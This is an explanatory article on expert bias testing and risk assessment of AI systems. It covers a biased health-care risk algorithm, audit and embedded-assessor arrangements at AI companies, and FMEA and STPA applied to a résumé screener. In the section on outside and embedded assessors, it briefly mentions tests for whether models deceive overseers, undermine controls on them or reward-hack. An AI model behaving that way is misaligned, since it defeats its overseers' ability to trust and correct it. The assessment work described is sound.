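# Bias testing and risk assessment of AI models by ethicists, safety engineers and other domain experts

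## What expert testing of an AI model looks for

Organisations run bias tests and risk assessments on an AI model to learn whether it treats some groups of people worse than others and what other harm it could do, and to decide whether to release it or keep using it. Software engineers can do part of this work. For the rest, organisations bring in domain experts, who are trained in a field that bears on the system's effects, such as ethics, safety engineering, medicine or employment law. A model can pass the technical checks its makers thought to run and still be wrong about the people it scores. A well-documented example from American health care dates from 2019.

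### The health-care algorithm

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so they use software to help choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Each year, it calculated a patient's risk score from the previous year's insurance claims data (age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medication and costs, but not race). At the hospital in the study, a score above the 97th percentile automatically put the patient forward for the programme. A score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider the programme for them.

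The score predicted the patient's medical costs. The makers used cost as a stand-in for illness, which was standard in the industry. This seems reasonable, since sicker people generally cost more to treat.

The researchers had something outsiders rarely get: the inputs, outputs and objective of a commercial model, together with the medical records of the people it had scored. Obermeyer and colleagues drew on 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White, over 2013 to 2015. They tested calibration, meaning whether people with the same score turn out alike on average whatever their race. In symbols, the model is free of this kind of bias if

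E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

where R is the score, Y is the outcome and E is the average. The answer depended on what they put in for Y. With cost as the outcome, the model roughly passed: at the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. With illness as the outcome, it failed. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The gap arose because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of conditions. An accurate forecast of cost was therefore a biased forecast of illness, and leaving race out of the inputs did nothing to prevent that.

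Obermeyer and colleagues give two estimates of what measuring illness directly would change. One comes from a simulation that started with the patients above the 97th percentile and replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients from below that line until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the group above the line rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because the swaps relied on recorded illness, which a working model has to predict.

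The other estimate comes from models that the researchers trained themselves, which differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The group chosen by chronic conditions accounted for a modestly smaller share of all costs, 12.1% compared with 16.5% for the group chosen by cost. This estimate is a better guide than the first to what a hospital could have achieved by changing the target.

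Seeing the fault took knowledge of health care. Someone had to know that some insured people do not get treatment when they are ill. Distance, transport, jobs and child care keep poorer patients away, and some Black patients distrust the health system for historical reasons such as the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. Even equal spending could hide unequal need. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* explained that more of the spending on Black patients went on emergencies, such as complications of diabetes. Someone also had to know that the programmes mainly prevent sudden deteriorations and do not lower costs overall, which made total cost a doubtful target even apart from race.

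The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and confirmed the result. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a target that combined health with cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cautions that the original finding rests on one algorithm at one medical centre. The national replication largely resolves this concern for this product, but not for its competitors. New York regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose product it was, telling it to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

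### The basic terms

Bias here means a systematic difference in how a system treats different groups of people or how well it works for them, whether or not anyone intended it. Testers usually start with protected groups, whose members share a trait on which the law forbids discrimination, such as sex, race, age or disability. A model can also work badly for people the law doesn't mention, such as patients who live far from a hospital.

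A hazard is a system state that can lead to harm under some conditions. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, a set of teaching slides for safety engineers, distinguishes a hazard from the accident or loss that follows when circumstances are bad enough. In the hospital, a very sick patient with a score below the referral line was a hazard, and it led to a loss if the doctor relied on the score and the patient went without care.

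A risk is a possible harm, considered together with its likelihood and severity. *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) voluntary framework for managing AI risk, uses nearly the same definition but also counts good consequences. Risk assessment means listing the possible harms, rating them and deciding what to do about each.

An audit is a systematic check of a system against stated criteria, by insiders or outsiders. The developer is the organisation that builds or sells the system, and the deployer is the one that uses it on people. In the 2019 case, UnitedHealth was the developer and the hospital was the deployer. The two may know very different things about a model. NIST's *Appendix A*, which lists who does what in AI work, warns that technology bought from others can be opaque and that the seller's tolerance for risk may not match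 the buyer's.

### Where bias enters

The usual diagnosis when a model treats groups differently, "biased data", is often too vague to act on. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds pictures of women and the problem shrinks, because the detector had lacked examples. The other has a model that predicts how suitable job candidates are, and it rarely picks women. He adds more women's records but nothing changes, because the model had learned to predict the ratings people gave to earlier candidates, and those ratings favoured men.

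Data can be biased because some groups hardly appear in it. About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection, came from the United States and 2.1% from India, and models trained on it did worse on some categories of Indian pictures. Even a perfectly representative sample contains few examples of a group that makes up 5% of the population, so a model may do worse for that group. Complete and accurate data can still reflect inequality. In 2018, women led 5% of the largest US companies. Better sampling cannot settle whether an image search for "CEO" should reproduce that proportion, because that is a question about values.

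The health-care model and the imaginary hiring model were both faulty because they predicted the wrong quantity. In Suresh and Guttag's notation, Y is what the developer wants to know, such as a candidate's real ability, and t is the process that turns Y into a recorded label Ŷ, such as a manager's rating. The model learns to predict Ŷ. If t works differently for men and women, collecting more records only adds more labels with the same distortion. The remedy is to change the label, and Obermeyer and colleagues observe that producing a new one takes "deep understanding of the domain".

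A model can also be biased because it applies one formula to groups for whom the same measurement means different things. Results of HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, vary in complex ways with ethnicity and sex, so a single model of diabetic complications may suit no group well even if every group is equally represented in the data.

Finally, experts look at how people use the output. *ECHO* (2025), a paper on anticipating harms from AI, notes that a tool built to assist a decision often ends up making it. Human review of the output is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. In the 2019 study, 19.2% of the patients who entered the care programme were Black. Picking patients at random among those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those among them with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%. The doctors corrected only a small part of the bias.

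Poor testing can hide any of these faults. Suresh and Guttag point to two photo datasets that researchers used to test face-analysis software, in which darker-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images. Software could fail badly on those women with little effect on its overall score.

### What each kind of expert contributes

Statisticians establish whether a difference between groups exists, how large it is and how much of it could be chance. They are less able to explain the difference from the data alone. *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) gives the example of visa decisions, where the same data could come from a system in which religion affects who gets a visa or from one in which it does not. Telling the two apart takes experiments or knowledge of how visa offices work.

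Subject specialists can say what a label really records and whether a substitute would be better. In a hospital they are clinicians and health-policy researchers, and in hiring they are recruiters, occupational psychologists and people who have done the job. NIST gives them a role in interpreting test results as well as in design.

Ethicists examine what people affected by a system are owed. Whether a care programme should go to the most expensive patients or the sickest is a question of justice as well as medicine. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* interprets the 2019 case as a continuation of past injustice, because mistreatment had helped to keep Black patients away from care and the algorithm then treated their absence as a sign of good health. Ethicists also ask whose view of an error counts. Suresh and Guttag note that in predictive policing, the police may care most about missing a dangerous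 person, while residents may care most about an innocent person being flagged.

Safety engineers study the whole system of software, staff and procedures. They start with the losses they want to prevent and work back to the hazards that could cause them, including hazards that arise when every component works as designed. A safety engineer reviewing the care programme would have wanted to know what a doctor sees on the screen and what happens to a patient whose score never triggers a prompt.

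None of these experts is likely to find every problem alone. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that in the 2019 failure, data scientists may not have seen how unequal access would distort a cost measure, ethics and compliance staff may not have known enough about fairness statistics to audit it, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. This is conjecture, but it fits the facts.

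NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) has an even longer list of contributors to design, which includes members of affected communities and specialists in diversity, equity and inclusion. Part of the list may be removed, because the framework is under revision and the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion.

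### A résumé-screening model and the stages of an assessment

The same problem occurs in hiring, where it is easy to count. *Responsible Engineering*, a textbook chapter, warns that résumé screeners might learn from past discrimination and reject most female applicants. Suppose a vendor (the developer) trains a model on past hiring records and sells it to an employer (the deployer). The model scores each résumé, and the employer interviews the applicants who score above a cut-off and rejects the others. In one hiring round, 1,000 men and 600 women apply.

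Organisations divide up an assessment in different ways, but the work usually includes six stages.

1. Scoping. The team writes down what the model is for, whom it will score and which harms are plausible. Here, that means finding out which jobs the employer is filling and what the vendor's records counted as a successful applicant.

2. Testing. Statisticians compare results for different groups, for instance with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Other experts look for hazards, or deliberately try to make the system behave badly, which is called red teaming.

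3. Rating. The team judges how likely and how severe each harm is, so that it can deal with the worst first.

4. Repair. The developer may change the data, the label or the model. The deployer may move the cut-off or change what recruiters do with the scores. The team then tests again, since a repair can create a new problem.

5. Release decision. Someone with authority approves the system, restricts it or refuses it, with the organisation's legal duties in view. NIST assigns responsibility for oversight to senior management and the board, and recommends that the people who verify and validate a system be different from those who tested it.

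6. Monitoring. Applicants change, vendors update their models and recruiters find their own ways of using the scores, so the deployer keeps measuring, records complaints and errors, and gives people a route to challenge a result. The 2019 study was a late check of this kind, on a product that had already been scoring patients for years.

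## How organisations appoint experts and give them access and authority

An expert may find that the résumé-screening model rejects too many women, but someone else usually decides whether the vendor delays the sale, pays to fix the model or tells the employer. How much the finding influences that decision depends on who appointed the expert and on what terms. Organisations use six main arrangements. The table gives their usual terms, which a contract or law can change.

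| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | What the experts see | Can they stop a release? | Can they publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house reviewers | The company | Most internal material | Only if management gives them that power | Only with permission |
| Ethicists in product teams | The company, often through the product's own managers | The team's daily work | Rarely; they persuade | Only with permission |
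| Internal review committee | Senior management | Cases that staff refer to it | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Outside advisory board | The company | What the company shows them | No; they advise | Members can speak out or resign, within any confidentiality terms |
| Contracted auditor | Usually the client being audited | What the contract allows | Not unless a law or contract makes release depend on the audit | Depends on the contract or law |
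| Resident assessor | The company agrees to host them; some take no fee | Internal systems, within agreed limits | No; they report | Yes, after the company has removed confidential material |

### Experts on the payroll

In-house reviewers do most of the risk assessment at the companies that build the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for these companies, describes a process in which internal teams assess first what a model can do and then how well its safeguards work. Outside assessors can add to both stages, and the developer decides when and in how much depth.

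A reviewer employed by the résumé vendor can open the training records, ask the engineer who picked the label why she picked it, and run a new test the same afternoon. But the vendor also sets the reviewer's salary and decides whether anyone outside the company learns the result.

Some companies place ethicists in product teams, where they can influence a design early. Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed people in these roles for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) and found a gap between what companies promised about ethics and what their teams did. Ethics was hard to prioritise because teams worked towards launch dates. Managers rewarded progress on metrics, and ethical improvements are hard to quantify. Frequent reorganisations also cut ethics staff off from the colleagues and knowledge they relied on. Anyone who raised an ethical problem took a personal risk, especially if they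 came from a marginalised background. Interviews can't establish how common this is across the industry, but it is plausible, because ethicists with no formal power have to persuade colleagues whose targets conflict with their advice.

A review committee takes the decision away from the product team. Microsoft requires its staff to report a planned use of AI as sensitive if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. A résumé screener would qualify because it can affect who gets a job. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI reviews the reported cases and advises on conditions, and the company can refuse the work. Microsoft says this process led it to turn down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body-worn and dashboard cameras. Reviewers inside a company can therefore stop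 a sale if senior management backs them, but they depend on staff to report the right cases. The public learns only about the decisions that Microsoft chooses to describe.

### Outside advisory boards

Members of an outside advisory board should be freer to object because they have careers elsewhere, but two companies' experience shows that they may still have little power.

In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google, which had chosen the members, dissolved the council a little over a week after announcing it, before its first meeting.

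The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, lasted longer and had some success. In 2019 Axon accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on its body cameras. In spring 2022 the board voted eight to four against even a limited trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop mass shootings. Nine board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The prospect of a public walkout, together with wider criticism, probably influenced the company more than the vote had. In-house reviewers seldom have this leverage, and board members lose it once they resign.

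### Contracted auditors and outside testers

A contracted auditor does a defined piece of work for a client, and who that client is affects what the auditor can find. An auditor hired by a vendor of résumé-screening software can examine the model and its training records, but may not see how employers set the cut-off score. An auditor hired by an employer can check which applicants got interviews, but can examine the model only as far as the vendor allows. Either audit can therefore miss a fault in the other party's work.

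Developers of general-purpose models also use outside testers for particular risks. Since GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI has given independent organisations early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, they tested the model's ability to work alone for long periods, deceive its overseers and attack computer systems, among other abilities. The testers applied their own methods, and OpenAI used the results to supplement its own evaluations.

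The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), a US nonprofit that works on digital rights, recommends that auditors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they examined. The version matters because a clean audit from March may not apply to a résumé-screening model that the vendor retrained in June.

### Resident assessors at Anthropic

Resident assessors work inside a company for weeks or months while remaining employees of another organisation. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outsiders ongoing "employee-like access" so that they could check whether it kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI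 models. Anthropic says that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or would help malicious people. Outsiders are to examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture.

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic, and access similar to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic says it cannot veto what they publish. However, it can require them to remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides whether a passage belongs in one.

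The first large test of these terms came in November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly to analyse data.

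METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what the missing evidence concerns, but they have to trust METR's judgement that it supports the conclusions.

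METR's review of an Anthropic risk report, published two weeks earlier, followed older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that these terms let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, but the reviewers had worked only from the company's own report. The resident team saw far more, including much that Anthropic wanted to keep from competitors. Deeper access probably improves an assessor's conclusions while making it harder to show the public the evidence behind them.

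### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to Anthropic's pledge on 12 September 2026 by promising employee-level access too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Depending on what each assessment needs, they can see some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, such as unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the access falls short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also judges the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. Transluce agrees that the access it received is not comparable to an employee's.

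Each assessor has a different subject. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Transluce will examine whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task.

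Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than assessment. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but it is awkward for an independent assessor to assess a company that might buy it.

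Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually detailed terms for a six-week pilot starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member involved and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it requested and what it received. If they disagree, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

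Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it first and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results on such models. This is a serious limit because a company may rely on a powerful internal model for months before the public gets anything similar, and outsiders would learn nothing from Transluce about the model's behaviour in that time. The board committee, however, will receive the complete findings.

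Apollo Research agreed to publish what OpenAI employees say in discussions only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This prevents an offhand remark from becoming a finding. It also gives OpenAI some control over what Apollo can report from staff, which matters because they often know about problems that the documents leave out. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

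### The White House accord and state law

Both companies' arrangements also relate to a promise to the US government. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed voluntary safety standards that included independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). The accord set no deadlines, but six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to some on 3 December.

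By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It must also announce how and when it will introduce technical controls. The White House says these controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. By the same date, the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

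The deadlines commit the companies more to appointing people than to producing results. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work and that the pledges remain voluntary. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, meet the deadline and publish nothing for a year. Combining an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee is still sensible, because the auditor can then report to someone above the managers responsible for the product.

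The law can require an audit, and Illinois has passed an audit law. Other proposals differ mainly in who would do the assessment. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* lists several, including private organisations that certify models against set requirements, a single independent testing body, and a government office that approves systems before release. The government office would have the power to keep a product off the market, which no in-house team has.

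### Are outsiders more independent?

The usual argument for outside experts is that they can report bad news without risking their jobs. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly designed system of outside assessment could miss the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is New York City's law requiring bias audits of hiring tools, which seems too narrow to have changed much. In 2025 it recommended that practitioners decide what an assessment is for and then check that it is independent enough for that purpose. By this standard, an in-house team may be the best choice for finding and fixing faults early in the résumé model, but the vendor's claim to customers that the model is fair needs to be checked by someone the vendor cannot overrule.

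Payment is the most familiar obstacle. An auditor chosen and paid by a company has a reason to keep that company happy. Anyone whose living depends on demand for audits has the same incentive. One person who wrote about audits for Fortune, for example, also sells them. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially. METR and Transluce go further and refuse fees. This removes the most obvious conflict, but someone else has to fund the work, which limits how many staff a small nonprofit can afford. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support resident evaluators, including with funding.

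Evaluators who refuse fees can still have personal ties to the companies they assess. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable relationships would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR is too small for the job, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

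The point about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares its arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, but examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot remove them. METR is there because Anthropic agreed to it. Gyges goes too far in treating this as proof that METR is no check at all, since METR told the public that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, a disclosure that was inconvenient for Anthropic. Publicity is a weaker sanction than a regulator's order, but Axon's case suggests that companies do respond to it.

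Access also limits independence, because an assessor who is entirely free to speak may still have little to report if the company chose what to show. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that resident assessment "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Publishing refused requests, as Transluce plans to do, is a good partial remedy because it lets readers tell whether assessors found nothing or were unable to look.

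The scope of an assessment also determines whose problems it can uncover. OpenAI's four assessors are focusing on whether models obey their developers and whether safeguards work. None of them is assigned to test whether a model ranks women's résumés below men's, so their involvement is not evidence that an employer's screening tool built on an OpenAI model is fair.

Finally, an independent auditor must also be competent. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), a British research institute, found AI assurance fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examined the case for making it a profession. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* lists quality, skills and access to information among the market's main problems. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, said in October 2026 that reviewers use inconsistent methods, which makes their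 results hard to compare. She added that testing a model alone can miss the effect of the software around it, which may let a weaker model outperform a stronger one.

Training more auditors will not be enough for the most advanced models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk that people lose control of AI, because companies do not yet make standard safety claims and there are no settled methods for checking them. If she is right, assessors of this risk are offering expert opinion more than verification. Withholding their evidence then does more damage than it would in a financial audit, where readers at least know what rules the auditor applied.

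Hiring outcomes are easier to check, since anyone with the records can count who got an interview. An employer considering a résumé-screening model can therefore ask the vendor's auditor who paid for the audit, what the vendor refused to show, which version of the model the auditor tested, and whether the vendor could have kept an unfavourable report private.

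## How safety engineers find hazards before a system is used

Until an employer starts using the résumé-screening model, there are no rejected applicants to study. Safety engineers have long had the same problem with aircraft and nuclear plants, whose hazards must be found before the first accident, so they have developed methods for working out what could go wrong from a description of the system. Two of these methods now appear often in work on AI. Engineers using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) list the ways each part of a system can fail and rank the failures. Those using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) start from the harm and look for unsafe actions anywhere in the system, including actions by the people in it.

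### FMEA on the résumé screener

The US military introduced FMEA in 1949 and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s, according to *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022). The steps below follow the description in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022). Suppose the vendor assigns the FMEA to one of its engineers, a recruiter and an employment lawyer.

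1. Function. The team lists everything the model has to do. One item is to judge from the dates on a résumé how much relevant experience an applicant has.

2. Failure mode. The team asks how this could go wrong. The model might mark people down for a career break even when they have as much experience as other applicants.

3. Effect. Qualified people who stopped work to look after children, most of them women, don't get interviews. The team scores the severity at 8 out of 10.

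4. Cause. The managers whose decisions the model learned from rarely hired anyone with a career break. The team scores the likelihood of occurrence at 5.

5. Controls. Before the rejections go out, a recruiter glances at a few of the low-scoring résumés. This might catch the problem but probably won't, so the team scores detection at 6.

6. Priority. The team multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number: 8 × 5 × 6 = 240, out of a possible 1,000.

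7. Action. The team deals with the highest numbers first. If the employer agrees that a recruiter will read every résumé with a career break, the team might lower the detection score to 2, and the number falls to 80.

The detection scale is easy to misread because a high score usually means that a failure is hard to detect. *Data-driven FMEA approach for hazard identification and risk evaluation in digital health* follows this convention. Rismani and colleagues word the scale the other way, from least to most likely to be detected. This is probably a slip, but a team that used the scale as worded would give priority to the failures it was most likely to catch.

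The check also has to come early enough to prevent harm. *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a study of how a hospital handles tissue samples during surgery, scores the chance of catching a failure before the next step or before it does harm. By that definition, a yearly bias audit should not improve the résumé screener's detection score, because the employer has already rejected a year's worth of applicants by the time the auditors see the pattern.

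Multiplying the scores creates a more serious problem. Suppose the software reads résumés as blank pages when they are in a format that many blind applicants use, and the employer rejects them all. The team scores this fault 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection. Another fault, which wastes a minute of recruiters' time by showing an applicant's previous jobs in the wrong order, scores 3, 4 and 5. Both products are 60, so the method treats the two faults as equally urgent, even though the first shuts blind people out of jobs.

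This happens because the scores are ranks. They put harms in order but don't measure the distances between them, so a severity of 10 isn't necessarily five times as bad as a severity of 2. Tying the scores to real frequencies doesn't solve the problem. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) works through an FMEA of a clinical process with a machine-learning step. Its ten-point occurrence scale runs from failures in fewer than 0.01% of cases to failures in more than 5%. The frequencies at the two ends differ at least 500-fold, but the scores differ only tenfold.

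Some teams therefore look at severity separately. In *Use of failure mode and effects analysis for risk analysis*, a study of how staff manage experimental drugs in clinical trials, the team acted on every failure with the top severity score as well as those that ranked highest overall. This rule would catch the harm to the blind applicants, but a harm scored one point below the maximum could still rank low on the list.

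In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) goes further and argues that FMEA is unsuitable for AI. FMEA suits hardware, where parts break at random and engineers can measure how often. Software fails because of its design, and it fails again whenever the same conditions return. If the résumé screener has learned to penalise career breaks, it will do so throughout the hiring round rather than in a random 5% of cases, so the team needs to know how many applicants have had one.

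Khlaaf's objection to the scores is convincing, but it is weaker against the list, because writing down how each function could fail is useful even if nobody multiplies the scores. Recent work has also made the list longer. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA to causes such as unclear rules about whom to tell when something goes wrong, and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, medical physicists and software developers asked language models to suggest failures of a radiotherapy tool that earlier analyses might have missed. But listing separate failures is a poor way to find harm that arises when several parts work together as intended.

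### STPA on the same system

The engineer Nancy Leveson proposed the theory behind STPA in the early 2000s, when software was making systems too complicated to understand by studying each part separately. In this theory, safety depends on how a system's parts, including people and organisations, interact. Leveson and John Thomas later turned the theory into a method with four steps.

The team begins with losses, meaning outcomes that the people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable. These can include much more than injury. For example, *E-LENS* (2025), a method for checking AI systems against ethical requirements, includes loss of fairness. For the résumé screener, the team might list a qualified applicant losing a fair chance of a job, the employer missing capable staff, and an applicant's private information leaking.

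It then names the hazards that could lead to those losses, such as the system rejecting qualified applicants from one protected group more often than equally qualified applicants from another. Reversing a hazard gives a constraint that the system must obey, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains in an analysis of advanced AI. Here, equally qualified applicants must have the same chance of an interview whatever their group. The remaining steps make this constraint specific enough to build from.

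Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what information comes back. The vendor, at the top, controls the model by choosing the training records and deciding when to retrain. The employer's hiring manager sets the cut-off score and tells recruiters how to use it. The model sends each recruiter a list of scores, and the recruiter invites or rejects the applicants, who are at the bottom.

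Much less information comes back up. The employer can judge from the work of the applicants it hires whether choosing them was a good decision, but it never sees the work of those it rejects, so neither it nor the vendor learns which of them would have done well. The team can see this gap in the diagram before anyone tests the model.

The model's place in the diagram depends on how the employer uses it. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, found that a system meant to advise a professional can in effect control that person if the organisation requires people to follow the system's output. The same applies to a recruiter who needs a manager's permission to reject a high-scoring applicant, even if the vendor calls the product decision support.

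In the third step, the team goes through each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. STPA gives four possibilities.

| How an action can be unsafe | Example from the résumé screener |
|---|---|
| Someone takes it when they should not | The recruiter rejects a qualified applicant whose score is low because of a career break |
| Someone fails to take it | The recruiter does not open a résumé that the software could not read |
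| Someone takes it too early or too late | The vendor announces that it has retrained the model after the employer has already screened a round of applicants |
| Someone continues it too long or stops too soon | The employer keeps its old cut-off after the retrained model starts to score some groups lower |

A complete entry includes who acts, what they do or fail to do, the circumstances, and the resulting hazard. For example, the recruiter rejects an applicant below the cut-off without reading the résumé when the low score reflects a career break, which leads to the unequal rejection of qualified women.

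The fourth step is to explain why a reasonable person might do this. Perhaps the recruiter thinks the score measures ability, when it measures resemblance to people managers hired in the past. Perhaps the screen shows only a number, or the recruiter has 200 résumés to finish by the afternoon. Perhaps nobody has ever told the recruiter that a rejection was a mistake. The team calls each explanation a loss scenario.

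Each scenario suggests a requirement for someone in the diagram:

- The vendor must state on the recruiter's screen what the score predicts and flag any career break that lowered it.
- The hiring manager must give recruiters enough time to read the résumés near the cut-off, and must not penalise them for disagreeing with the model.
- A second recruiter must read a random sample of the rejected résumés without seeing the scores, and report the mistakes to the employer and the vendor.
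- The vendor must announce any retraining in advance, and the employer must not use the new version until someone has tested it and checked the cut-off.

The people who build the model are responsible for only part of this work. If a qualified applicant is rejected, the employer can use the diagram to trace the rejection to the person who should have prevented it.

### What STPA finds that FMEA misses

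STPA's clearest advantage is that it can reveal a hazard when no part has failed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI system can work exactly as trained and still create a hazard. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon found an example in a Dutch project to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies. The model warns doctors to order tests early. An audit of the model alone could find its accuracy and fairness acceptable, but it would not include the doctor, who might misunderstand an imperfect warning or trust it too much, and a baby could die as a result.

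Hiring has a similar hazard on a larger scale. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) observes that a few vendors dominate the market for résumé-screening software. If many employers use the same model, it may reject the same person everywhere, whereas separate human recruiters would probably have disagreed. Each employer could pass a bias test even if some applicants could not get a job anywhere in the industry. An STPA would reveal this only if the team included several employers in its diagram, which the vendor is better placed to do than any of its customers.

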